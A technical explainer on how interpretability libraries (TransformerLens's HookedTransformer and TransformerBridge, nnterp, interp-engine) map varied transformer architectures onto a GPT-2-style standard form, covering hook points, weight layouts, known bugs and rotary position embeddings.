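# Fitting different transformer architectures into one standard form for interpretability

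## The standard form and the models that depart from it

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what a neural network computes internally by reading and changing the numbers that pass between its parts. A transformer language model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which processes each token separately. Researchers mostly get open models from the company Hugging Face, which hosts model weights and maintains Transformers, a Python library for running them. The library has separate code for each model family, and the families differ in the names of their parts, the layout of their weight matrices and the order of operations. As a result, an experiment written for one family's code rarely runs on another's.

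TransformerLens, an open-source interpretability library, maps every model onto a standard form with one set of component names, tensor shapes and places to intervene. The template is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

### The GPT-2 block

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 blocks with 12 attention heads each. According to Modular's *Step 01*, part of a tutorial on rebuilding the model, it represents each token by 768 numbers, widens them to 3,072 inside the MLP, accepts up to 1,024 tokens and has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. TransformerLens records a model's dimensions and architectural options in a config, where these sizes are named `n_layers`, `n_heads`, `d_model`, `d_mlp`, `n_ctx` and `d_vocab`. Hugging Face's GPT-2 config has the same numbers under other names, such as `n_embd` for `d_model`. Another size, `d_head`, is the width of a single head, here 768 / 12 = 64.

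Take one prompt with token ids $t_1, \dots, t_n$. The model looks up a vector for each token and adds a learned vector for its position:

$$x_i = W_E[t_i] + W_{pos}[i]$$

$W_E$ has shape [d_vocab, d_model] and $W_{pos}$ has shape [n_ctx, d_model]. The result, $x$, is the start of the residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads from and adds to, with one vector per token. The stream has shape [batch, pos, d_model] throughout the model, where "batch" is the number of prompts and "pos" is the number of tokens.

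Before each layer reads the stream, layer normalization (LayerNorm) centres every token's vector, scales it to unit variance and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

The mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ run over the 768 coordinates of one token, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Write $u = \mathrm{LN}_1(x)$. Each head $h$ then computes a query, a key and a value for every token:

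$$q^h = uW_Q^h + b_Q^h, \qquad k^h = uW_K^h + b_K^h, \qquad v^h = uW_V^h + b_V^h$$

Over all heads these have shape [batch, pos, n_heads, d_head]. The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$S^h_{ij} = \frac{q^h_i \cdot k^h_j}{\sqrt{d_{head}}} \ \text{ for } j \le i, \quad -\infty \text{ otherwise}; \qquad A^h = \mathrm{softmax}(S^h)$$

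The $-\infty$ stops a token from attending to later ones. $A$, the attention pattern, has shape [batch, n_heads, query_pos, key_pos]. Each head averages the values with these weights, and a last matrix brings the result back to the width of the stream:

$$z^h = A^h v^h, \qquad a = \sum_h z^h W_O^h + b_O, \qquad x_{mid} = x + a$$

The MLP reads the updated stream through a second LayerNorm and adds its own output, with $f$ a smooth nonlinearity (GELU, in GPT-2) and hidden activations of shape [batch, pos, d_mlp]:

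$$x_{post} = x_{mid} + f\big(\mathrm{LN}_2(x_{mid})W_{in} + b_{in}\big)W_{out} + b_{out}$$

After the last block, a final LayerNorm and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ (shape [d_model, d_vocab]) turn each vector into logits, one score for each possible next token. GPT-2 reuses its embedding matrix for the unembedding, so $W_U = W_E^\top$. A program that expects two separate matrices has to copy the embedding matrix, as Modular's *Weight adaptation* does.

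### Weights by head

GPT-2's weight file stores the query matrices $W_Q^h$ of all 12 heads in a block together with their key and value matrices, in a single matrix, `c_attn`, of shape [768, 2304]. The first third of its columns produces the queries, the second the keys, and the last the values. With heads and columns numbered from zero, the query matrix of head 3 is columns 192 to 255, its key matrix is columns 960 to 1,023, and its value matrix is columns 1,728 to 1,791. Its output matrix is a set of consecutive rows in another matrix, `c_proj`.

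This arithmetic is easy for one model, but it changes from model to model. GPTBigCode is a close relative of GPT-2 in which all heads share one key head and one value head. It also has a fused `c_attn` matrix, but that matrix splits into one part of width d_model and two of width d_head, and the file stores it transposed, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.gpt_bigcode module*. GPT-2's column numbers would therefore pick out the wrong weights. Most other families store `q_proj`, `k_proj` and `v_proj` as separate matrices, according to TransformerLens' *HuggingFace Model Analysis Guide*.

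In the standard form the head has an axis of its own. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ have shape [n_heads, d_model, d_head] and $W_O$ has shape [n_heads, d_head, d_model], so `W_Q[3]` is the query matrix of head 3 in any model. This suits analysis because the head is usually the unit that researchers want to study, and because a head's behaviour depends on its weights mainly through two products. Leaving out the biases and the constant $\sqrt{d_{head}}$, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is

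$$u_i \, W_Q^h W_K^{h\top} \, u_j^\top$$

and what head $h$ adds to the stream at token $i$ is

$$\sum_j A^h_{ij} \, u_j \, W_V^h W_O^h$$

In GPT-2, one could multiply $W_Q^h$ by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and $W_K^h$ by the transpose of its inverse without changing any attention scores. A column of $W_Q^h$ therefore means little by itself, but one can interpret the QK product. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026), a listing of the library's attention code, shows the QK and OV products as properties, so `attn.QK[3]` and `attn.OV[3]` return them for head 3. The code stores each product as a pair of factors because a full 768 × 768 product has 589,824 entries, while its two factors together have 98,304.

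### Hook points

Activations, the tensors that exist only while a model runs, are harder to access than weights in ordinary code for PyTorch, the framework in which nearly all these models run. A hook point is a named place in the forward pass where a researcher can read or replace an activation. In TransformerLens, it is a module that returns its input unchanged until someone attaches a function to it. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, this function receives the activation tensor. If it returns nothing, the run continues as before, and if it returns a tensor of the same shape, the model continues with that tensor instead. The method `run_with_cache` records the activations at all hook points in one pass, while `run_with_hooks` attaches functions for one pass and then removes them.

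The following code silences one attention head in two models:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

def silence_head_3(z, hook):
    z = z.clone()
    z[:, :, 3, :] = 0        # axes: batch, pos, head, d_head
    return z

for name in ["openai-community/gpt2", "EleutherAI/pythia-160m"]:
    model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(name, device="cpu")
    logits = model.run_with_hooks(
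        "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of",
        fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.attn.o.hook_in", silence_head_3)],
    )
```

This hook point precedes the Hugging Face module `gpt_neox.layers.5.attention.dense` in Pythia-160m, a GPT-NeoX model, and `transformer.h.5.attn.c_proj` in GPT-2. Both modules receive a tensor of shape [batch, pos, d_model] with the heads side by side. TransformerBridge reshapes it to [batch, pos, n_heads, d_head] before passing it to the function. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.attention module* describes this conversion as a step in building every bridge.

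The shape matters as much as the name. Suppose one of the models had delivered the tensor as [batch, n_heads, pos, d_head], an order that attention code often uses internally. The same line would then have erased the fourth token's entry in every head, and with a prompt of this length Python would have raised no error. (Agreement in names and shapes does not make head 3 of block 5 do the same job in both models, of course. It only makes the question easy to ask.)

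Some hook points are off by default in the older TransformerLens code because they use a lot of memory. For example, the separate contributions of the heads to the residual stream, $z^hW_O^h$, together have shape [batch, pos, n_heads, d_model], which in GPT-2 is twelve times the size of the residual stream. The model computes them only when the user sets `use_attn_result` in the config.

### Two routes, two sets of names

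A library that reimplements a model runs its own forward pass, with hook points built in, and loads the original weights into it. TransformerLens' older class, HookedTransformer, works this way.

A wrapper runs the Hugging Face model itself and adds standard names and hook points. TransformerBridge, the class in the code above, and the nnterp library are both wrappers.

*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced TransformerBridge on April 17, 2026, as a way to avoid rewriting each new architecture by hand. The release also renamed the hook points. The old names describe an activation's role, while the new ones consist of a component name followed by `hook_in` or `hook_out`, so a reader who knows the component tree can guess them.

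| Activation | Old name | New name | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | `hook_embed` | `embed.hook_out` | [batch, pos, d_model] |
| Position embedding | `hook_pos_embed` | `pos_embed.hook_out` | [batch, pos, d_model] |
| Stream into the block, $x$ | `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` | `blocks.0.hook_in` | [batch, pos, d_model] |
| Queries, $q$ (keys and values alike) | `blocks.0.attn.hook_q` | `blocks.0.attn.q.hook_out` | [batch, pos, n_heads, d_head] |
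| Attention pattern, $A$ | `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` | the same | [batch, n_heads, query_pos, key_pos] |
| Weighted values, $z$ | `blocks.0.attn.hook_z` | `blocks.0.attn.o.hook_in` | [batch, pos, n_heads, d_head] |
| Attention output, $a$ | `blocks.0.hook_attn_out` | `blocks.0.attn.hook_out` | [batch, pos, d_model] |
| Stream after attention, $x_{mid}$ | `blocks.0.hook_resid_mid` | `blocks.0.ln2.hook_in` | [batch, pos, d_model] |
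| MLP output | `blocks.0.hook_mlp_out` | `blocks.0.mlp.hook_out` | [batch, pos, d_model] |
| Stream out of the block, $x_{post}$ | `blocks.0.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.0.hook_out` | [batch, pos, d_model] |

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* gives `attn.hook_out` as the new name for `hook_resid_mid`, but the alias map in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module* gives `ln2.hook_in`. The alias map must be right, because `hook_resid_mid` is the stream after attention, $x + a$, while the output of attention is only $a$. The guide also omits the batch axis from the attention pattern's shape, so code that indexes patterns on the bridge should check how many axes they have.

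The third disagreement is over whether the old names work without any setup. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, they work on any bridge, but according to the hook documentation, the user must first call `enable_compatibility_mode()`. That call also rewrites the weights unless the user passes `no_processing=True`. Using the new names in new code avoids the issue and is prudent anyway, because Larson lists removing the old names among the candidate changes for version 4.0.

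### Where other models depart from GPT-2

Few models since GPT-2 have kept its block unchanged, and TransformerLens has added a config option for nearly every change. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/config/HookedTransformerConfig.py* (2026) documents each option, and together they are a reasonably good list of the differences a standard form has to accommodate.

When `positional_embedding_type` is "rotary", the model rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle proportional to the token's position, just before the dot product. It adds no position vector to the stream, so the position-embedding row of the table above does not apply. `rotary_dim` sets how many coordinates of each head rotate, and `rotary_base` sets how quickly the angles shrink from one pair to the next.

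If `n_key_value_heads` is set, the model uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. The first axis is then shorter in $W_K$ and $W_V$ than in $W_Q$, and `W_K[3]` no longer corresponds to query head 3 alone.

A gated MLP (`gated_mlp`) has a third weight matrix because its hidden activations are the product of two projections of the same input, $f(uW_{gate}) \odot uW_{in}$. A mixture of experts has many MLPs in one layer and a router that picks a few of them for each token. `num_experts` sets the number of MLPs and `experts_per_token` sets how many the router picks, and the config rejects one setting without the other.

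The option `parallel_attn_mlp`, used for GPT-J, makes attention and the MLP read the same input, so $x_{post} = x + a + m$, where $m$ is the MLP's output. Such a block has no $x_{mid}$ and therefore no `hook_resid_mid`.

Models differ in which normalization they use and where they apply it. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square and applies a learned scale, without subtracting the mean or adding a learned shift. Google's Gemma 2 normalizes both the input and the output of each layer. It also softcaps attention scores and the final logits by replacing each value with cap × tanh(value / cap), which smoothly limits it to a fixed range. Gemma 3 replaces softcapping with RMSNorm on queries and keys. It uses one rotary base in its sliding-window attention layers, where each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens, and a different base in its other layers.

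The table below compares eight models. "Sequential" means that the MLP reads the stream after attention has added to it, as in GPT-2. The newest of the eight, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B, has an ordinary sequential block with RMSNorm, according to mlx.void.app's *Chapter 9 · Full transformer block*. But its attention is a hybrid. Only some of its 24 layers compute an attention pattern, and the others carry a running state from token to token.

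| Model | Position encoding | Key-value sharing | MLP | Block wiring | Norm | Other departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned, added to the stream | None | Plain | Sequential | LayerNorm before each layer | – |
| GPT-J | Rotary on part of each head, adjacent coordinates paired | None | Plain | Parallel | One LayerNorm for attention and MLP together | – |
| GPT-NeoX | Rotary on part of each head | None | Plain | Parallel | Separate LayerNorms for attention and MLP | – |
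| Llama 3 | Rotary | Grouped | Gated | Sequential | RMSNorm before each layer | – |
| Gemma 2 | Rotary | Grouped | Gated | Sequential | RMSNorm before and after each layer | Softcapped scores and logits; sliding window in every other block |
| Gemma 3 | Rotary, base 10,000 in sliding-window blocks and 1,000,000 in the rest | Grouped | Gated | Sequential | RMSNorm before and after each layer, and on queries and keys | Sliding window in most blocks |
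| Mixtral | Rotary | Grouped | Mixture of 8 gated experts, 2 per token | Sequential | RMSNorm before each layer | – |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Rotary, in full-attention blocks | Grouped, in full-attention blocks | Gated | Sequential | RMSNorm before each layer | No attention pattern in the remaining blocks |

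## Choosing between reimplementing a model and wrapping its Hugging Face code

A developer can bring a new model into the standard form by reimplementing it, as HookedTransformer does, or by wrapping its Hugging Face code, as TransformerBridge and nnterp do.

Reimplementing a model takes four steps. The developer translates Hugging Face's config into the library's, writes a function that renames and reshapes the weights, adds any operation that the library's components lack, and compares the resulting logits with Hugging Face's. For the query weights in GPT-2's first block, the second step looks roughly like this:

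```python
W = hf_model.transformer.h[0].attn.c_attn.weight     # [768, 2304]
W_Q, W_K, W_V = W.split(768, dim=1)                  # three [768, 768] matrices
state_dict["blocks.0.attn.W_Q"] = einops.rearrange(
    W_Q, "m (head h) -> head m h", head=12           # [12, 768, 64]
)
```

Once the weights are in place, the library no longer uses Hugging Face's code. Every intermediate value is a variable in the library's own code, so the maintainers can put a hook point on it or compute it in a different order. The drawback is that many architectures need some new arithmetic in the third step, and mistakes there are easy to miss because a model with one wrong constant still returns logits of the right shape.

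A wrapper reimplements little or none of a model's arithmetic, but it relies on details of Hugging Face's code that can change between versions, such as each module's name and whether it returns a tensor or a tuple. It also depends on the attention kernel, the GPU routine that computes attention. The faster kernels never store the full attention pattern, so a wrapper can expose the pattern only if the model runs eager attention, Hugging Face's simpler and slower implementation.

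A wrapper also can't support some interventions. In HookedTransformer, a researcher can supply a residual stream and run only the later layers by setting `start_at_layer`. TransformerBridge raises an error for this option because the loop over layers is inside Hugging Face's `forward()` method. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, workarounds would either break easily when Hugging Face changes its code or corrupt the model's state. TransformerBridge does support stopping early with `stop_at_layer`.

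### From HookedTransformer to TransformerBridge

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after he left Anthropic's interpretability team and found few open-source tools for looking inside models. Anthropic's internal tool, Garcon, inspired much of the interface, according to TransformerLens. Nanda chose a single transformer implementation with options for many GPT-style models, so that a researcher could move an experiment to another model by changing the model's name. This made the code hard to read, and TransformerLens' *Getting Started* sends newcomers to a separate, minimal GPT-2 implementation instead.

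Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, took over maintenance of TransformerLens in April 2024 and released version 2.0 soon after. By then the file of shared components had 18 classes in almost 3,000 lines. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer called missing models one of the most common complaints he had heard from users. Many people did not know how to add a model, and those who did had trouble making the logits match Hugging Face's. Automated tests were of limited help with families like LLaMA, whose smallest model, at 7 billion parameters, was too big to test routinely.

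Meyer listed three possible remedies: a general wrapper for Hugging Face models, plugins that people could publish on their own, and a config system that shared more code between models. He thought it very likely that none of them would be the eventual solution, but the project chose the wrapper.

The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI show how slow the old route of reimplementing a model could be. By October 2024 a contributor had proposed code for OLMoE, the family's mixture-of-experts model. OLMoE needed normalization of queries and keys and a new router setting, and the later OLMo 2 needed its norms after each layer rather than before. According to the commit notes in TransformerLens (*A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*), later contributors reimplemented the OLMoE changes, and the combined work entered the main code only around March 2026.

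The library also had errors in some models it already supported. TransformerLens' *Releases* lists a correction to the rotary base for the Llama 3.1 models in version 2.8.1, which the package index piwheels dates to October 26, 2024 (*transformer-lens*). Version 2.9.0 followed three weeks later and fixed the Bloom models, which had produced strange text when they reused cached keys and values. According to TransformerLens, it also brought several other models closer to their behaviour in Transformers. Anyone who studied one of these models before its fix was studying a slightly different model from the one its developers released.

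In 2025 Meyer proposed the wrapper on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects. He asked for $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring, and said that $30,000 would let him manage the library for the rest of the year. Nanda, who had suggested the application, funded the two months and disclosed that several of his own projects would benefit. Meyer planned for the wrapper to load any PyTorch module, not just Hugging Face models, so that researchers in closed environments could use it on private models. After the beta release, he reported that it covered 90% of use cases and, hypothetically, almost 5,000 models, compared with 200 in TransformerLens 2.

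Jonah Larson became primary maintainer in February 2026 and released version 3.0 on April 17. According to Larson, rewriting each architecture by hand had made support lag behind the models people wanted to study, and every difference from Hugging Face's version could cause bugs. With the bridge, a developer instead writes an architecture adapter, a class that locates the standard components inside a Hugging Face model.

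Larson claims that the release supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families in 2.0. This comparison slightly overstates the growth, because an architecture here is roughly one Hugging Face model class, and a family can have several. The number of models is an even weaker measure, because it includes any upload to Hugging Face that uses a supported class, and the TransformerLens developers have never run most of these uploads.

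#### What users lost

Version 3.0 dropped the `move_model` parameter and the `cache_all` function, both of which Meyer had marked for removal two years earlier. It also deprecated HookedTransformer, and replaced short model names such as `gpt2`, now deprecated, with full ones such as `openai-community/gpt2`. The bridge leaves the weights as Hugging Face stores them unless the user asks for changes, whereas HookedTransformer rewrote them on loading.

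Four loading options had no counterpart in the new loader, `boot_transformers`:

- `n_devices` split a model across several GPUs.
- `move_to_device` set whether the loader moved the model to its device.
- `first_n_layers` loaded only the first layers of a model.
- `n_ctx` changed the context length.

Two of the removed options soon came back. The loader's documentation from June 2026 includes `n_devices` and `n_ctx`, although the migration guide from the same month still lists both as removed. One can probably replace `first_n_layers` with `hf_config_overrides={"num_hidden_layers": 6}`, since Hugging Face should then build a six-layer model and ignore the surplus weights. The new loader also has options of its own. It accepts a model that the user has already loaded, such as a quantized one, and it can load checkpoints from earlier in training for Pythia and a few other models.

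#### The 3.x releases since April

By early September 2026, the TransformerLens project claimed to support more than 15,000 models in over 140 architecture families. Much of the growth came from a single large change that summer. The notes for that change list Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 as co-author of dozens of new adapters. Larson had said in April that he was building a Claude tool for drafting adapters.

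According to the notes to that change, the developers had verified only 1,109 of the 15,585 models listed as supported in July, or about 7%. For some of the largest architectures, they ran only tiny models because the full ones did not fit on the test machine. The 15,000 figure is therefore best read as the number of models that ought to load, and researchers can look up whether the model they need has been verified.

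HookedTransformer still works in the 3.x releases. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* says the next major version will remove it, though Larson said in April that this was intended but not yet officially decided. The migration guide sets no hard deadline for existing projects that don't need new architectures. But by June the project had disabled HookedTransformer's acceptance tests because of a fault in the test setup, and TransformerLens' *Contributing* warns that changes to the class now get essentially no acceptance testing. Projects that depend on it would be safer pinning their TransformerLens version.

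### nnterp, a lighter wrapper

*nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) takes wrapping further by recomputing nothing. It builds on NNsight, a library that lets researchers read and change a PyTorch model's activations from inside a `with model.trace(...)` block. NNsight works with any Hugging Face model but keeps that model's own names, so the layers are at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama.

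nnterp's class `StandardizedTransformer` renames the modules. Every model gets `embed_tokens`, `layers`, `ln_final` and `lm_head`, and every layer gets `self_attn` and `mlp`. In GPT-2 this means that `transformer.h` becomes `layers`, `attn` becomes `self_attn` and `transformer.ln_f` becomes `ln_final`. The names are close to Llama's, so a Llama model needs hardly any changes. For a model that nnterp does not recognize, the user can supply the few names it needs in a `RenameConfig`.

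Renaming alone would not be enough, because some layers return a tensor and others a tuple with the tensor inside. Llama's own layers switched from one to the other in version 4.54 of Transformers. nnterp therefore adds accessors such as `layers_output[5]`, `attentions_input[5]` and `mlps_output[5]`, which always read and write the tensor itself. The following line adds the output of layer 3 to that of layer 10 in any supported model:

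```python
model.layers_output[10] = model.layers_output[10] + model.layers_output[3]
```

(In practice one has to save layer 3's output in a variable first, because nnterp requires the user to access activations in the order in which the model computes them.)

With nnterp, users can read attention patterns for most supported models, but only if they set `enable_attention_probs=True`, which makes the model run eager attention. No module in Hugging Face's code outputs the pattern in a standard way, so nnterp reads a local variable inside the attention function. If Hugging Face renames that variable, nnterp may no longer be able to read the pattern.

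The paper's abstract puts coverage at 16 architecture families and more than 50 model variants, but the body puts it at 21 families. An appendix lists 26 model classes that Dumas tested, four of which still lack complete support for attention patterns. Dumas does not explain the different figures, which may come from how the models are grouped (Gemma, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 could be one family or three). GPT-NeoX, the architecture of the Pythia models, is not among the 26.

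nnterp's missing features matter more to many researchers. In the paper, Dumas lists access to queries, keys and values, the intermediate activations of the MLP, and the router logits of mixture-of-experts models as future work. nnterp has since moved to the NNsight team's GitHub organization, but according to nnterp's *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers*, access to queries, keys and values was still on the wish list in version 1.3.0, last of four items that Dumas had ordered by usefulness. The package description does not mention access to MLP intermediates or router logits.

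These activations are not out of reach, because NNsight still gives access to every original module. But the researcher is then back to model-specific code. Silencing head 3 in block 5, which took the same line for GPT-2 and Pythia in TransformerBridge, looks like this in nnterp:

```python
from nnterp import StandardizedTransformer

model = StandardizedTransformer("openai-community/gpt2")
with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
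    z = model.layers[5].self_attn.c_proj.input
    z[:, :, 192:256] = 0                     # head 3 has 64 columns
    logits = model.logits.save()
```

The path uses standard names up to and including `self_attn`, but `c_proj` is the GPT-2 name for the output projection. In Llama 3 8B, this module is called `o_proj`. Each head is 128 wide, so head 3 corresponds to columns 384 to 511.

### Accuracy

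Dumas' main argument for wrapping is that reimplementations do not exactly match the original models. Some of the mismatch is only rounding, because adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different results, especially in half precision. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a standard deviation of around 0.002 for the error in HookedTransformer's logits when running Mixtral in half precision. Few interpretability results would depend on a difference that small. Errors like the wrong rotary base in Llama 3.1 are a better argument for wrapping, because they change what the model computes and can go unnoticed for a long time.

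A wrapper avoids such errors only where it leaves the computation to Hugging Face. TransformerBridge recomputes part of the attention layer in many models to offer standard hook points inside attention, and this led to similar bugs. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 pairs the coordinates of its rotary embedding differently from Llama, but the bridge's attention code used Llama's pairing, so its logits were off by up to 13.6. Work on ByteDance's Seed-OSS model also revealed that the bridge's components were always in training mode, so models whose config has nonzero dropout could randomly drop attention weights and give different outputs for the same prompt.

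The developers found and fixed both bugs while adding the two models in the summer of 2026. Wrapping was partly responsible, since it keeps the original model in memory, where it is easy to compare against. But the bugs also show that "the bridge runs the Hugging Face model" is not quite accurate for every architecture. nnterp has fewer features, so there are fewer places for bugs to occur.

A reimplementation should be more stable than a wrapper, since Hugging Face can rename a module without affecting code that no longer uses it. But the reimplementation's loader still has to read Hugging Face's config and weights, and both change. When version 5 of Transformers moved the setting for the fraction of each head to rotate from `rotary_pct` into a nested field, TransformerLens needed a helper function to find it. With either approach, researchers can avoid such changes by using the same version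 of Transformers throughout a project.

### Speed and memory

The published speed comparisons help little in choosing. Dumas argues that nnterp inherits the performance of NNsight, which NNsight's own developers say is at least as fast as TransformerLens and uses less memory. He does not give the models, hardware or prompt lengths behind this claim, or report any measurements of nnterp itself. The analysis he cites is from 2024, so it compares NNsight with HookedTransformer, not TransformerBridge.

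The memory claim is plausible for long prompts. Llama 3 8B has 32 attention heads in each layer, so with a prompt of 8,192 tokens in half precision, the attention pattern of one layer takes

$$32 \times 8192^2 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 4.3 \text{ GB}$$

The residual stream at the same point takes 67 MB. HookedTransformer computes the attention pattern on every run, while nnterp by default lets the model use a kernel that never stores it. nnterp loses this memory saving when an experiment needs attention patterns, because it then has to run eager attention too.

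Hugging Face's code may itself be the bottleneck for large models. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) presents interp-engine, which the interpretability platform Neuronpedia built for its own website and released as open source on August 31, 2026. It runs models on vLLM, a program for serving language models to many users at once, and has 34 standard hook points. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a run about 7 times faster in a demonstration of one interpretability method. These are the developer's own figures, and the announcement does not state the hardware.

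interp-engine does not quite fit either route. vLLM has its own code for each architecture, so the engine wraps a reimplementation that other people maintain. Its results can therefore differ from Hugging Face's for the same reasons as HookedTransformer's. Lin says that Neuronpedia compared the outputs for more than 50 models with those of Transformers and other interpretability libraries, and that this also uncovered errors in some of the other libraries.

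A wrapper is usually better for new work because it supports new models sooner and leaves less computation to reimplement, and so fewer chances for error. Which wrapper to use depends mostly on whether the experiment requires looking inside the attention layer.

| Need | Route | Reason or caution |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys, values or single heads across many models | TransformerBridge | Same names and shapes inside attention; compare logits with Hugging Face if the model is not verified |
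| Residual stream, or outputs of whole attention and MLP layers | nnterp | Leaves the computation to Hugging Face |
| A new model that has no adapter yet | nnterp with a `RenameConfig` | Needs only a few module names |
| A private PyTorch model | TransformerBridge with a custom adapter | Accepts models from outside Hugging Face |
| Small models trained from scratch | TransformerBridge's `boot_native` | Builds a randomly initialized model without Hugging Face |
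| Continuing a project written for HookedTransformer | HookedTransformer at a fixed version, or TransformerBridge with `enable_compatibility_mode()` | The next major version is due to remove HookedTransformer |
| Starting the forward pass at a middle layer | HookedTransformer | TransformerBridge raises an error |
| High throughput on large models | interp-engine | Speed figures come from its developer |

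## Mapping rotary position embeddings

GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream once, before the first block. Most newer models use a rotary embedding (RoPE), which rotates the queries and keys inside each attention layer. A library that computes attention itself has to match the original model's rotation exactly, or its attention scores will be wrong by an amount that depends on the distance between tokens.

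*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rotary position embeddings (RoPE). EleutherAI, the research group that trained GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia, brought the method to a wider audience that year with *Rotary Embeddings*. The group compared position encodings in otherwise identical models of about 125 million parameters. Validation loss was 2.759 with RoPE and 2.809 with learned position vectors like GPT-2's. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls RoPE a core component of transformers for language, vision and 3D data.

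### Rotation in two dimensions

Suppose a query and a key have only two coordinates each. Su and colleagues wanted to modify the query at position $m$ and the key at position $n$ so that their dot product depends only on the two original vectors and on $m - n$.

It helps to treat each vector as a complex number, $q = |q|e^{i\psi_q}$ and $k = |k|e^{i\psi_k}$. The dot product is then the real part of $q\bar{k}$, where the bar is the complex conjugate. Position can change a vector's length, its angle or both. When $m = n$ the distance is zero, so the product of the two lengths has to be the same at every position. The simplest solution leaves both lengths alone. (It isn't the only one. Queries could grow by a constant factor per token while keys shrink by the same factor.)

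The difference between the two angles also has to be the same whenever $m = n$, so a query and a key at the same position must turn by the same angle $\varphi(m)$. Moving one of them by one token must change the difference by a fixed amount wherever the pair is in the text. So $\varphi(m+1) - \varphi(m)$ is a constant $\theta$, and with $\varphi(0) = 0$ this gives $\varphi(m) = m\theta$. The position encoding is a rotation by an angle proportional to position:

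$$q' = q\,e^{im\theta}, \qquad k' = k\,e^{in\theta}$$

$$\mathrm{Re}(q'\,\overline{k'}) = \mathrm{Re}\big(q\,\bar{k}\,e^{i(m-n)\theta}\big) = |q||k|\cos\big(\psi_q - \psi_k + (m-n)\theta\big)$$

In ordinary coordinates, the rotation at position $m$ takes $(a, b)$ to $(a\cos m\theta - b\sin m\theta,\ a\sin m\theta + b\cos m\theta)$. With $\theta = 1$ and $q = k = (1, 0)$, the dot product of the rotated query at position 5 and the rotated key at position 3 is $\cos 2 \approx -0.416$, and it is the same at positions 105 and 103.

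A real head has many coordinates, so RoPE groups them into pairs and turns each pair at its own rate. Counting pairs from zero, pair $p$ turns by

$$\theta_p = \text{base}^{-2p/\text{rotary\_dim}}$$

radians per token. Let $R_m$ be the matrix that turns every pair by its angle for position $m$. With queries and keys as row vectors,

$$(q_i R_i)(k_j R_j)^\top = q_i R_i R_j^\top k_j^\top = q_i R_{i-j} k_j^\top$$

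because turning forward by $i$ steps and back by $j$ steps is the same as turning by $i - j$.

A rotary head doesn't necessarily prefer nearby tokens. In the two-coordinate example, the score is −0.990 at a distance of three tokens and 0.960 at six. Su and colleagues also argue that RoPE makes scores decay with distance, but their proof concerns an upper bound on the score, from which one can infer little about any particular head.

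### The rotated share and the base

Some models rotate only part of each head. *GPT NeoX 20B* describes a model that rotates the first 25% of the coordinates. In EleutherAI's experiments, this fraction gave the best balance of performance and computational efficiency. Pythia-160m uses the same fraction, so in each 64-coordinate head the first 16 coordinates rotate and the other 48 have no position encoding.

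TransformerLens records the number of rotated coordinates as `rotary_dim`, here 16. Hugging Face configs often contain a fraction instead, and Hugging Face's *modeling rope utils* multiplies it by the head width and rounds down.

The number of rotated coordinates sets where the rotation stops and also appears in the exponent of $\theta_p$. The slowest pair in Pythia-160m turns by $10{,}000^{-14/16} \approx 0.0003$ radians per token. If a developer correctly rotated 16 coordinates but used the full head width of 64 in the exponent, that pair would turn by 0.133 radians per token, about 420 times too fast.

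The base is 10,000 in *RoFormer*, 500,000 in Llama 3.1 and 1,000,000 in Code Llama. A wrong base doesn't affect pair 0, whose exponent is zero, but it changes the rotation of every other pair. With a base of 10,000 in Llama 3.1, pair 6 would turn by 0.42 radians per token instead of 0.29. The angle error grows with the distance between tokens, so a prompt of three or four tokens is a poor test of the base.

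Rounding can also cause errors. The half-precision format bfloat16 cannot represent 257, so a program that stored positions in it would give the tokens at positions 256 and 257 the same angle. TransformerLens computes the angles in at least 32-bit precision and converts only their sines and cosines to the model's format.

### Which coordinates form a pair

The formula for $\theta_p$ doesn't specify which two coordinates make up pair $p$. GPT-J pairs adjacent coordinates, as *RoFormer* does. GPT-NeoX and the Hugging Face code for Llama split the rotated coordinates into two halves and pair each coordinate in the first half with the coordinate at the same position in the second.

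With `rotary_dim` = 4 and a base of 10,000, there are two pairs, which turn by $10{,}000^0 = 1$ and $10{,}000^{-1/2} = 0.01$ radians per token.

| Model | Pair turning by 1 radian | Pair turning by 0.01 radians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Coordinates 0 and 1 | Coordinates 2 and 3 |
| GPT-NeoX | Coordinates 0 and 2 | Coordinates 1 and 3 |

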